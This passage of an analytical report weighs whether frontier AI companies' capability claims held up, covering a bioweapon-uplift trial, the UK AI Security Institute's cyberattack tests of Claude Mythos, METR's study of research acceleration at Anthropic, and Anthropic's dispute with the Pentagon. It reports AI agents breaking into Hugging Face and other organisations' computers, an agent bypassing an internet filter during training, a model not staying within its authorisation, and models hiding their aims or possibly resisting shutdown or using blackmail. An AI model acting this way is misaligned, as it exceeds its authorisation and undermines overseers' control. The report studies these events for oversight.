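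So few people finished that the trial could not have detected a modest benefit on its main measure. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Compared with the internet alone, AI could therefore have somewhat reduced the chance of success, made no difference, or more than doubled it. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have come out since.

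The trial is good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists. Anyone who told a legislator that they did was exaggerating. But Anthropic had written only that it could not rule out such help, and the trial doesn't rule it out either, because its results are consistent with a doubling of the success rate. OpenAI's phrase "on the cusp" was a stronger claim. The trial counts somewhat against it, but the phrase is too vague to test precisely.

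### Were officials the target?

Most of the inflated claims were sales talk for customers, developers and investors. Meta wanted developers to choose Llama, and OpenAI wanted customers to choose Astra. Officials may have read the same announcements, but they were not the main audience.

OpenAI overstated a price drop in its March 2025 filing for the White House's AI Action Plan. This case is less famous, but it is the best example of a company inflating a claim to policymakers. OpenAI sets its own prices, so it had the information to get this right, though the broader point the error supported was true. In its own filing, Anthropic also went beyond the evidence it offered by stating flatly that powerful AI "will" arrive under this administration.

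Congress also reacted quickly to the espionage report. Senator Chris Murphy said that AI would "destroy us" unless regulation became a national priority, and LeCun told him that people who wanted regulatory capture were playing him. The House Homeland Security Committee asked Amodei to testify. Anthropic surely expected officials to read the report. But LeCun criticised Anthropic's motive more than its facts, and his accusation would be stronger if he had shown that the attack did not happen as Anthropic described.

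This evidence does not prove that frontier AI companies won defense contracts by exaggerating, because none of these cases involves a proven inflated claim in a bid for a government contract or in a private briefing for officials. Outsiders have little chance to check, since the Pentagon papers that The Intercept obtained do not include the briefings. In January 2025 Axios reported that Altman was due to brief government officials behind closed doors about a coming generation of highly capable AI agents. A day later, he told the public to cut its expectations. Without a public transcript, outsiders cannot tell whether he gave the officials the same advice or told them something much more exciting, which would be the kind of case the critics need.

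## Which company claims held up under outside testing?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described as "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". It withheld the model from the public and offered it only to a small group of industry partners, so that they could prepare before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic said that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software but, as security researchers normally do, it withheld the details of most of them until the software's makers could fix them. Outsiders therefore had to take the most alarming part of the announcement on trust.

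The announcement worried officials and irritated sceptics. It is the best case for checking whether a frontier company's warnings go beyond its evidence, because a government body published its own test results for the model about a week later.

### The sceptics' case against Mythos

Gary Marcus thought Anthropic had made Mythos look more dangerous than it was. In one demonstration, Mythos attacked a web browser that was running without one of its normal protections. Browser makers add such protections because they expect to miss some flaws, so an attack that works only with the protections off would do much less harm to an ordinary user.

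Marcus also pointed out that other people had reproduced some of Mythos's findings with cheaper open models. If anyone can download a model that finds the same flaws, Anthropic protects few people by keeping its own model private. He argued that Mythos was about as capable as one would have expected from the pace of earlier models, and on that view it did not justify special alarm.

Other critics argued that Anthropic had a financial reason to describe its model as too dangerous to sell, because the company needed investors and the description made the model sound very powerful. Vague evidence made it harder for anyone to show that the danger was smaller than the company implied.

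### What the UK's AI Security Institute found

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked AI's hacking skills since 2023. The simpler kind is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text. On expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos succeeded 73 percent of the time.

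Such challenges test one skill at a time, but a real intrusion requires many steps in the right order. To test this, AISI built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic.

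Ten attempts is a small sample. If Mythos and Opus 4.6 were equally good, Mythos would still get all three full completions by chance about one time in ten. The average number of steps completed is better evidence of an improvement because it includes the attempts that didn't reach the end. Mythos was also still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so an attacker who could use more tokens might have got better results.

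Mythos failed on AISI's other simulated network, Cooling Tower, which represents the systems that run industrial equipment. AISI warned against reading much into this result, because Mythos got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the simulation and never properly reached the industrial part.

A month later AISI tested a newer version of Mythos, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10, the same as Mythos in April. Mythos's rise from three completions to six could easily be luck. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still come out that far ahead a little under one time in five. The Cooling Tower result is more convincing, because no model had finished that network before.

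AISI said that its simulated networks had no staff trying to stop the attack and lacked defensive software that many real companies use. It also said that Mythos faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI had given the model access to the network and told it to attack. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own once it was inside, but the institute could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

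Readers drew very different conclusions from the same results. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Willison (2026) wrote that AISI's analysis supported Anthropic's claims. Quinn, writing for the technology site Digit, thought it was still unclear whether Mythos was the fundamental threat Anthropic had described. They can both be right, because Willison was writing about how well Mythos finds weaknesses and Quinn about how dangerous it is to organisations that defend themselves.

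### How the objections fare against the results

AISI's results do not answer Marcus's objection about the browser, because AISI tested networks and not what Mythos could do to a browser with all its protections on. AISI's simulations also left out defences that real targets often have. The objection limits what Anthropic's demonstration can prove, but the network results are still evidence about poorly defended targets, of which there are many.

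Later events supplied a little of the missing evidence. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and Claude models got into other organisations' computers during tests that had gone wrong. Because these targets were real, it is hard to argue that frontier models can hack only in simulations, but the incidents don't show how Mythos Preview would do against a bank or a defense ministry.

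The objection about cheaper models has merit when it comes to finding flaws, but how much depends on the help those models had. Recognising a flaw in a few lines of code that someone has already picked out is much easier than finding it among millions of lines, so a fair comparison would give every model the same search. AISI's network test measured a different ability, chaining many steps together, and the older models fell short there. AISI's published comparison covered only closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but if Opus 4.6 averaged half of the 32 steps, a small open model would probably have completed fewer.

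GPT-5.5's result is stronger evidence than the open models' results against the idea that Anthropic alone held a uniquely dangerous tool. Within about five weeks of the announcement, AISI had found that GPT-5.5 could match the April version of Mythos on the same network. Anthropic's restriction therefore gave software makers an advantage of weeks, or perhaps a few months, which may have been worth having.

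Marcus was roughly right that Mythos was on trend in isolated skills, but probably wrong about long attacks. On single challenges, AISI described only continued improvement. AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the length by about 2.8 and the second by almost 6. AISI said that Mythos and GPT-5.5 had "substantially exceeded" even the faster rate, though it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

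Being on trend would not have made Mythos safe. If abilities grow sixfold in a year, a model that exactly matches the trend can still do things nobody has prepared for. Marcus's objection therefore weakens any claim that Mythos was a surprise, but it does little to show that the model wasn't dangerous.

The claim that Mythos was strikingly good at security work was not inflated. The evidence had been criticised as vague, but AISI's figures are specific, at least for network attacks. They don't confirm Anthropic's count of flaws or show whether it made the announcement to help raise money. The suggestion that Mythos was too dangerous to release remains a judgment about risk, and AISI's tests support it only for targets with weak defences.

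### Task length and the Epoch index

AI companies' general claim that their models were quickly taking on longer work has held up on a measure they do not control. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This "50 percent time horizon" was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR later corrected its method, which cut recent values by up to a fifth but hardly changes the trend.

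METR has since been able to say only that an early version of Mythos had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, because it considers its present tasks unreliable for anything longer. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post from Forecasting AI Futures, converted Mythos's jump on a broad capability index into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon, from 12 hours to 87. That estimate assumes the link between the index and task length continues into a range where nobody has measured it. The true figure could be 87 hours or 20, and METR cannot determine which with its present tasks.

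A 16-hour horizon also sounds more impressive than it is. The model still fails half the tasks of that length, and the tasks come with clear instructions and an agreed way to grade the result, neither of which most jobs have.

Epoch AI, the research group behind FrontierMath, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. Epoch puts the trend since 2024 at 14 to 15 points a year, and found that the best score had grown about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. Released models have therefore improved quickly, but at a fairly steady rate since 2024. Officials who were told in 2025 that AI was improving quickly were told the truth, but a claim in 2026 that the whole industry is speeding up further would need evidence beyond this index.

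### METR's study of research speed at Anthropic

That further evidence, if it exists, is mostly inside the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both say that AI is speeding up their own research. This claim matters because such a speedup is the first stage of recursive self-improvement, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to test. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November 2026, weeks before Anthropic's share sale, was the first detailed outside assessment of the claim.

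The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed around 15 Anthropic employees and examined scores for unreleased models, records of computing use, headcount, code output and internal surveys. Anthropic gave METR free tokens but no money, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

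METR compared how fast models' scores on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, grew before and after October 2025. For models that Anthropic never released, METR used the date when most of the company's employees could start using them. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Overall, most of the METR staff who worked on the project thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

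The benchmark result is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

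The result also depends on which models are included. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. If the early scores were too low, they account for part of the apparent acceleration. The lower figure also fits better with Epoch's fairly steady trend line for the whole industry.

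Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's newer internal models contradict the view that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady pace of progress. Anthropic finished training three of these models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The public models alone are consistent with a single jump, so only people with access to the company could have known otherwise from the data.

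METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the present acceleration, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One employee said hiring was probably the biggest factor. If the rate rose from 1 to 1.9 and 80 percent of the increase came from AI, AI alone raised it to about 1.7. But the 80 percent figure is subjective, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

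### How METR's result compares with the companies' figures

Anthropic had already published figures similar to METR's 1.9 times. It estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 times in its September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, and 1.7 times in the documentation for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains.

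The agreement is reassuring, but less so than agreement between two separate measurements would be. METR used Anthropic's index and scores. It neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it did not run them itself. An independent analysis of company data can catch bad reasoning and selective reporting, but it is less likely to catch a mistake in the original scores.

The larger figures in circulation measure other things.

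| Figure | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 12 times | Informal polls of Anthropic staff, October 2026 | How much faster people feel at their own work |
| 8 times | Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | Code merged per engineer, against its earlier years |
| 4 times | Anthropic staff using Mythos Preview | Estimated personal productivity |
| Over 2 times | Kwa, from the 8-fold figure | A researcher's total output |
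| 1.9 times | METR, Anthropic's models only | Growth rate of benchmark scores |
| 1.4 times | METR, all developers' models | Growth rate of benchmark scores |

The 12-fold figure came from Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR gave it very little weight. People are poor judges of their own speed. In a randomised trial METR ran in 2025 (abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*), 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks and believed afterwards that AI had cut their working time by 20 percent, when it had raised it by 19 percent. Models have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown tells us little about 2026. But the trial is still a good reason not to trust a poll, because the programmers were wrong even about whether AI was helping.

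Someone can also do a task much faster without gaining much. In a survey, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and about the value of the work to a person's team. An engineer who uses AI to make a chart in five minutes instead of two hours works 24 times faster, but if the chart was never worth two hours, the team gains far less than two hours of useful work.

Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that the 8-fold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if each new line is as good as the old ones, the figure would imply that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output. He stressed that this was his own opinion, that colleagues at METR disagreed, and that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second person had. The assumption about quality is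 the weak point, since AI tends to make code easy to produce and people may accept more of it than they need.

Anthropic was less careful about the 4-fold figure. After staff estimated that Mythos made them about four times as productive, the company wrote that it took the number seriously and that the number matched its own experience. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic gained as much from its AI as it would from having every technical employee work four times as fast without AI, in meetings and thinking as well as in coding. The author, who works for a nonprofit that studies AI safety, thought this very unlikely. METR's later estimate doesn't directly refute the 4-fold figure, because faster staff still have to wait for training runs, but it does show that a reader who took the staff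 estimates as the speed of AI progress would have been badly misled.

Tom's Hardware noted that Anthropic's June figures were self-reported and unaudited, and that the company published them days after filing to go public. METR's study partly removes that objection. Progress inside Anthropic had probably sped up, but by much less than the most quotable numbers suggested.

In one important case, Anthropic claimed too little. It told the public in August that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. METR read a private version of the same report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just under 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2x. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators and concluded that the public report "overall understates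 the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

A company that only wanted to impress investors would have published the higher number, but Anthropic had another motive, because its safety policy sets thresholds for this kind of acceleration. METR's companion study, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the danger from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. There is no proof that the threshold influenced the wording, and researchers who are unsure often choose the cautious phrase. But critics who look only for exaggeration would miss errors of understatement.

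Anthropic's reassurances have needed outside checking as much as its warnings. In an earlier review with a similar finding, METR (2026) did not think Anthropic's February report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models automating research was very low.

OpenAI has had no comparable review. In September 2026 it said that, by its own measurements, it had reached an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the system completed successfully. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. METR's findings at Anthropic make OpenAI's account more believable because the two companies use similar methods, but METR's figures don't measure how fast OpenAI is progressing.

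Both companies' claims are compatible with one of METR's more modest findings. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people and that it still contributes little fully autonomously, though there were signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Anthropic had said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, a figure based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. People supervise that work, so the figure should not be read as the share Claude does alone.

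### Forecasters with nothing to sell

People who do not profit from exaggerating what AI can do have often forecast lower test scores than the systems achieved. On one hard coding test, experts expected the best AI to score 14 percent in 2026, but it reached 33 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of experts, has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

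Specialists in AI safety also underestimated how much AI would speed up research. Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Because these specialists worry about fast progress, one might have expected them to guess too high.

An official who discounted every company forecast and relied on neutral experts would therefore have been too slow to expect these results. But the companies' dates for AGI may still be wrong. The institute's median expert still expects AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. That forecast uses a demanding definition, under which AI must beat nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Experts can underestimate how fast scores on a test will rise and still be right that the test covers only a small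 part of human work.

Extrapolating from METR's study has the same problem in reverse. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in that assessment, and its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study. The study measured a single doubling of the growth rate over one year, with wide error, which is weak evidence for any date.

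### Tests, real work and access

A company could report its test scores accurately and still be wrong to call its system AGI, because nearly all of these tests use tasks with a clear goal and a gradable result. METR warned that, for this reason, it might be overstating the acceleration. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR distinguishes "well-specified tasks", which a computer or a language model can grade, from "messy" ones that are harder to define. Much of the work in management, diplomacy and science is messy.

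A simulated attack on a weakly defended network provides little evidence of how well a model would do the logistics, intelligence and decision-making work that the Pentagon wanted from its prototypes. Even for cyber operations, a military would want to know whether a model can get past defenders who are looking for it, avoid being noticed, and stay within its orders. AISI's simulations did not measure the first two, and a high score would not establish the third. A success rate of 3 in 10 may be very useful to a criminal who can try thousands of targets, but it is much less useful to a commander who gets one attempt and must explain a failure.

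Companies also choose what to show outside evaluators. Since Anthropic had not released Mythos, AISI could test it only with the company's help. METR also needed company cooperation to access internal data, and Anthropic refused a few requests because it considered the information too sensitive. Companies are probably more willing to invite a test when they expect to do well, so the claims that outsiders have confirmed may not be typical.

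METR accepts no payment for this work, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens for its evaluations. Because METR needs access for future evaluations, it has some reason to stay on good terms with these companies. It published criticism of Anthropic in May and November 2026, which suggests that it is still willing to criticize companies it depends on.

Secrecy is a bigger problem than friendliness. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the November study, and METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its conclusions about risk and say where a redaction mattered, but it could not show readers the redacted material. It admitted that the public would have to rely on its judgment much more than is ideal.

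Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to speed up AI development. This is a reasonable argument for a company worried about speed, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would say the same thing.

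Companies can be more open about some subjects. Early in 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a study of whether AI agents might act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from omissions noted in the text, the companies held back nothing important to its conclusions. But competitors would gain little from learning how a model misbehaves, whereas a finding about what makes research faster could be worth billions to them. The claims that matter most to investors and governments will therefore probably remain the hardest for outsiders to check.

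## Do the companies act as if they believe their own claims?

Suppose two people selling used cars both say their cars are sound. Either could say so even if it were false, so a buyer learns little from it. One seller then offers to pay for any repairs during the first year. If that car is sound, the repairs might cost $200, but if it is about to break down, they might cost $3,000. If buyers will pay $1,000 extra for the guarantee, the owner of a sound car gains $800 by offering it and the owner of a bad one loses $2,000. The guarantee is a costly signal, an action that is expensive for someone who does not believe what they say.

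An action is evidence of sincerity to the extent that a liar would lose more by it than an honest person would, whatever the total expense. Frontier AI companies' promises to spend enormous sums on data centers don't prove that they believe AGI is near, though their supporters sometimes treat them as proof. A company that only expected to sell a great many chatbots and coding tools would need data centers too, and much of the money comes from investors. Even a company that gives up money for its beliefs may be wrong, just as an honest seller who guarantees a car may not know about a crack in the engine.

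### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 Anthropic accepted a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, but the two sides later failed to agree on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use the model for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. In a February 2026 public statement, Amodei said that frontier systems were not yet reliable enough to run weapons without human control.

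That month President Trump said he had directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a designation that lets the Pentagon bar a supplier's products from its contracts. He issued the formal determination four days later, on 3 March.

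Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic challenged him in two courts. In August a federal judge in California ruled for the company. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the judge found the designation invalid under one of the laws and unconstitutional as retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act.

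The courts disagreed less than these results suggest. The law in the California case requires a bad motive, and the appeals court did not dispute that Anthropic had none, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority on the appeals court read the law in its own case as requiring only a reasonable finding of risk, though the dissenting judge thought this law required malicious intent too. The government had given evidence that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. Officials feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

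Anthropic has asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling lets the government punish companies for refusing Pentagon demands, according to *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request. They pointed out that Hegseth had announced his decision before completing the required review, and called this order of events "the hallmark of pretext", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the administration urged the court on 18 November to refuse. Unless Anthropic wins in this court or on a further appeal, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work.

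By refusing the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic risked its contract, its sales to other agencies, and its sales to any contractor that used Claude for Pentagon work. Accepting would have cost it no money, and a company that cared only about winning defense contracts would have done so. OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work that February. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said the agreement protected limits similar to Anthropic's.

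The limit on weapons is also an odd thing for an exaggerating company to insist on, because Amodei was telling a buyer that his product was not good enough for a use the buyer wanted to keep available. Critics who say that AI companies oversell their systems to the military have to explain why Anthropic stressed its product's shortcomings and then went to court.

Anthropic may have refused for less flattering reasons. The contract was small compared with its revenue, and a reputation for standing up to the government may help it recruit researchers and win customers abroad. It may also have expected the Pentagon to give in. But these reasons explain the refusal better than they explain its conduct afterward, because by March Anthropic knew the consequences, and there is no public sign that it has dropped either limit since.

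The dispute is therefore good evidence against the idea that Anthropic says whatever will win defense contracts, but it does not support any forecast about AGI. Someone who expected AGI in fifty years could object just as strongly to mass surveillance, since today's models can already read far more messages than any team of analysts.

### Pauses and a shelved model

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted work on their most capable systems. OpenAI's first pause came after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the company had stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that the company delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

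OpenAI paused work on its models again in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reported that an agent in a training run had bypassed a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. (Inference means running a model to get answers.) The Associated Press instead connected the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. Days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorisation.

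Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August) reports that the company paused some of its own work after Claude models got into other organisations' computers during security tests. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, stopped using its riskier training environments.

Pauses like these can be expensive. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic owes $70.7 billion, nearly all of it for computing, in the year to September 2027. That is about $194 million a day, close to the ceiling of its Pentagon contract. A two-week pause can also use up a good part of a lead, since OpenAI matched Anthropic on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated corporate network within about five weeks. But both companies paused only some of their work, and chips that aren't training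 a model can serve customers. Outsiders don't know how many chips sat idle, if any did.

A shortage of chips might have made a pause convenient, because OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-6 Astra in August and would need a lot of computing power to serve it. This motive explains the August pause better than the September one, which covered evaluations and some use of the models as well as training. A company that only wanted to free chips for customers would have little reason to stop testing its models, because testing normally takes far less computing power than training.

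Publicity is a weak explanation for OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Few businesses that buy OpenAI's agents want one that does things nobody authorised, even if calling a model too good at hacking to release makes it sound powerful. The public also learned of the decision from a newspaper rather than an OpenAI announcement, although companies sometimes leak news that suits them.

Fear of lawsuits and investigations explains more. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, and a senator had opened an investigation. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that advocacy groups are suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. If OpenAI had carried on as before and its agents had attacked someone else, a plaintiff could have used the first incident as evidence of recklessness. Fear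 of liability is hard to separate from concern about the harm, because the harm creates the liability.

Much of this behavior may also be ordinary quality control. A company that finds a fault in a product has reason to delay it, whatever the company believes about the future of the technology. Meta, for example, delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), while Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

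The pauses are still some evidence of what the models can do now. If OpenAI and Anthropic had invented their models' hacking skills as a sales pitch, they would have had nothing to contain. Their behavior makes sense if they believe their current agents can break into computers and get around restrictions, which the incidents also suggest. They would have the same reason to pause whether they expected AGI in two years or twenty.

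### Behavior that fits the warnings poorly

In the same week that Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, it dropped a commitment to pause development if its safeguards were not adequate. Keeping that commitment might have hurt its business much more than refusing the Pentagon's terms. The commitment had been part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main safety document, until a new version took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

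Anthropic's old promise was fairly good evidence, at least on paper, that it believed in the danger, since a company that did not would have been foolish to bind itself. The new version is much weaker evidence because Anthropic is now prepared to pause mainly when it has a big lead, and a company with a big lead can stop for a while and still be ahead.

Anthropic can reply, as labs usually do, that stopping alone would only let others overtake it. But a company that did not believe in the danger would also be willing to promise to pause only when it was comfortably ahead.

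Fast releases pose the same problem when used as evidence. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, and on 1 September it said that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk in its safety policy. It began releasing the model on 3 September, although the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. On 12 September Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve AI's capabilities. Ten days later Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and on 9 November it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Observer notes that Anthropic promoted the November models for their lower cost and higher speed, so they may not have broken the spirit of his appeal.

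Racing to build AI is not evidence that a company doubts AI's promise, because a company that thinks AI will be enormously powerful has reason to hurry. A company that only wants to sell more software has reason to hurry too. Racing is consistent with believing that AI is dangerous only if the company also believes that stopping alone would do little good.

The timing of Anthropic's appeals has also made people suspicious. On 1 June 2026 the company announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1. Three days later it published *When AI builds itself*, its essay on recursive self-improvement. According to the Miami Herald, Anthropic wanted the world to keep "the option to slow or temporarily pause" development. Fortune (2026) overstated this request when it described the company as urging an industrywide pause while preparing to go public. Amodei's appeal in September came six weeks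 before the S-1 became public.

Investors could find good news in both documents. The June essay, which came out three days after a filing, included the eightfold rise in code per engineer, a figure likely to please them. An appeal for everyone to slow down would also do little damage to a company already near the front. But Amodei had been warning about AI for years before there were any shares to sell, and the share sale took most of 2026, so almost anything he wrote that year would have appeared close to some step in it.

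Some of the warnings clearly did not help the sale. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the frontier labs of "gambling with our lives", and a colleague put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10 percent, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). NDTV reported that the researcher left before his equity vested. Giving up shares weeks before a record sale is a costly and very clear sign of what he believed, but not of what the company believed.

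The State of AI, a small news site, discussed similar remarks by Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic. It argued that no bank selling the company's shares would have wanted him to make those remarks just before the sale, which seems right. The site also pointed out that most headlines had left out Hubinger's view that the risk from current models is low. He was worried about future systems capable of recursive self-improvement.

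### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's S-1, made public on 26 October 2026, describes the same technology as Amodei's essays, but for readers who can sue if it misleads them. If the company had been inventing dangers to influence lawmakers, one might expect it to play them down in a document meant to sell shares.

Anthropic warned of existential risk and wrote that people "within our organization" share this concern. According to Nolan, it also warned that autonomous systems could act harmfully "at scale without human intervention" and that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that the company also told investors that models could "resist shutdown" or use blackmail to keep themselves running.

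Mowshowitz still thought the S-1 played down the danger. He found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most problems of controlling AI as ordinary engineering. Amodei has been far more specific in public, putting the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. Including such odds in a prospectus would make it hard to sell shares, so the softer tone probably owes a lot to the bankers and lawyers. It could also mean that Anthropic as a company is less worried than its chief executive.

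The S-1 is more revealing about recursive self-improvement. Anthropic told investors that Claude models produce more and more of its code and "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". It presented this as a risk because a badly behaved model could introduce flaws into its successors. It also said that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their aims, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result".

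Anthropic went further in an updated filing, saying that it might soon reach its own threshold for "sharply accelerated AI-driven progress", although it had not found that any current model had crossed it. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying TechCrunch, adds that Anthropic admitted it had not always noticed a significant acceleration immediately. The company also did not currently expect that Claude could safely design new frontier models without meaningful human oversight.

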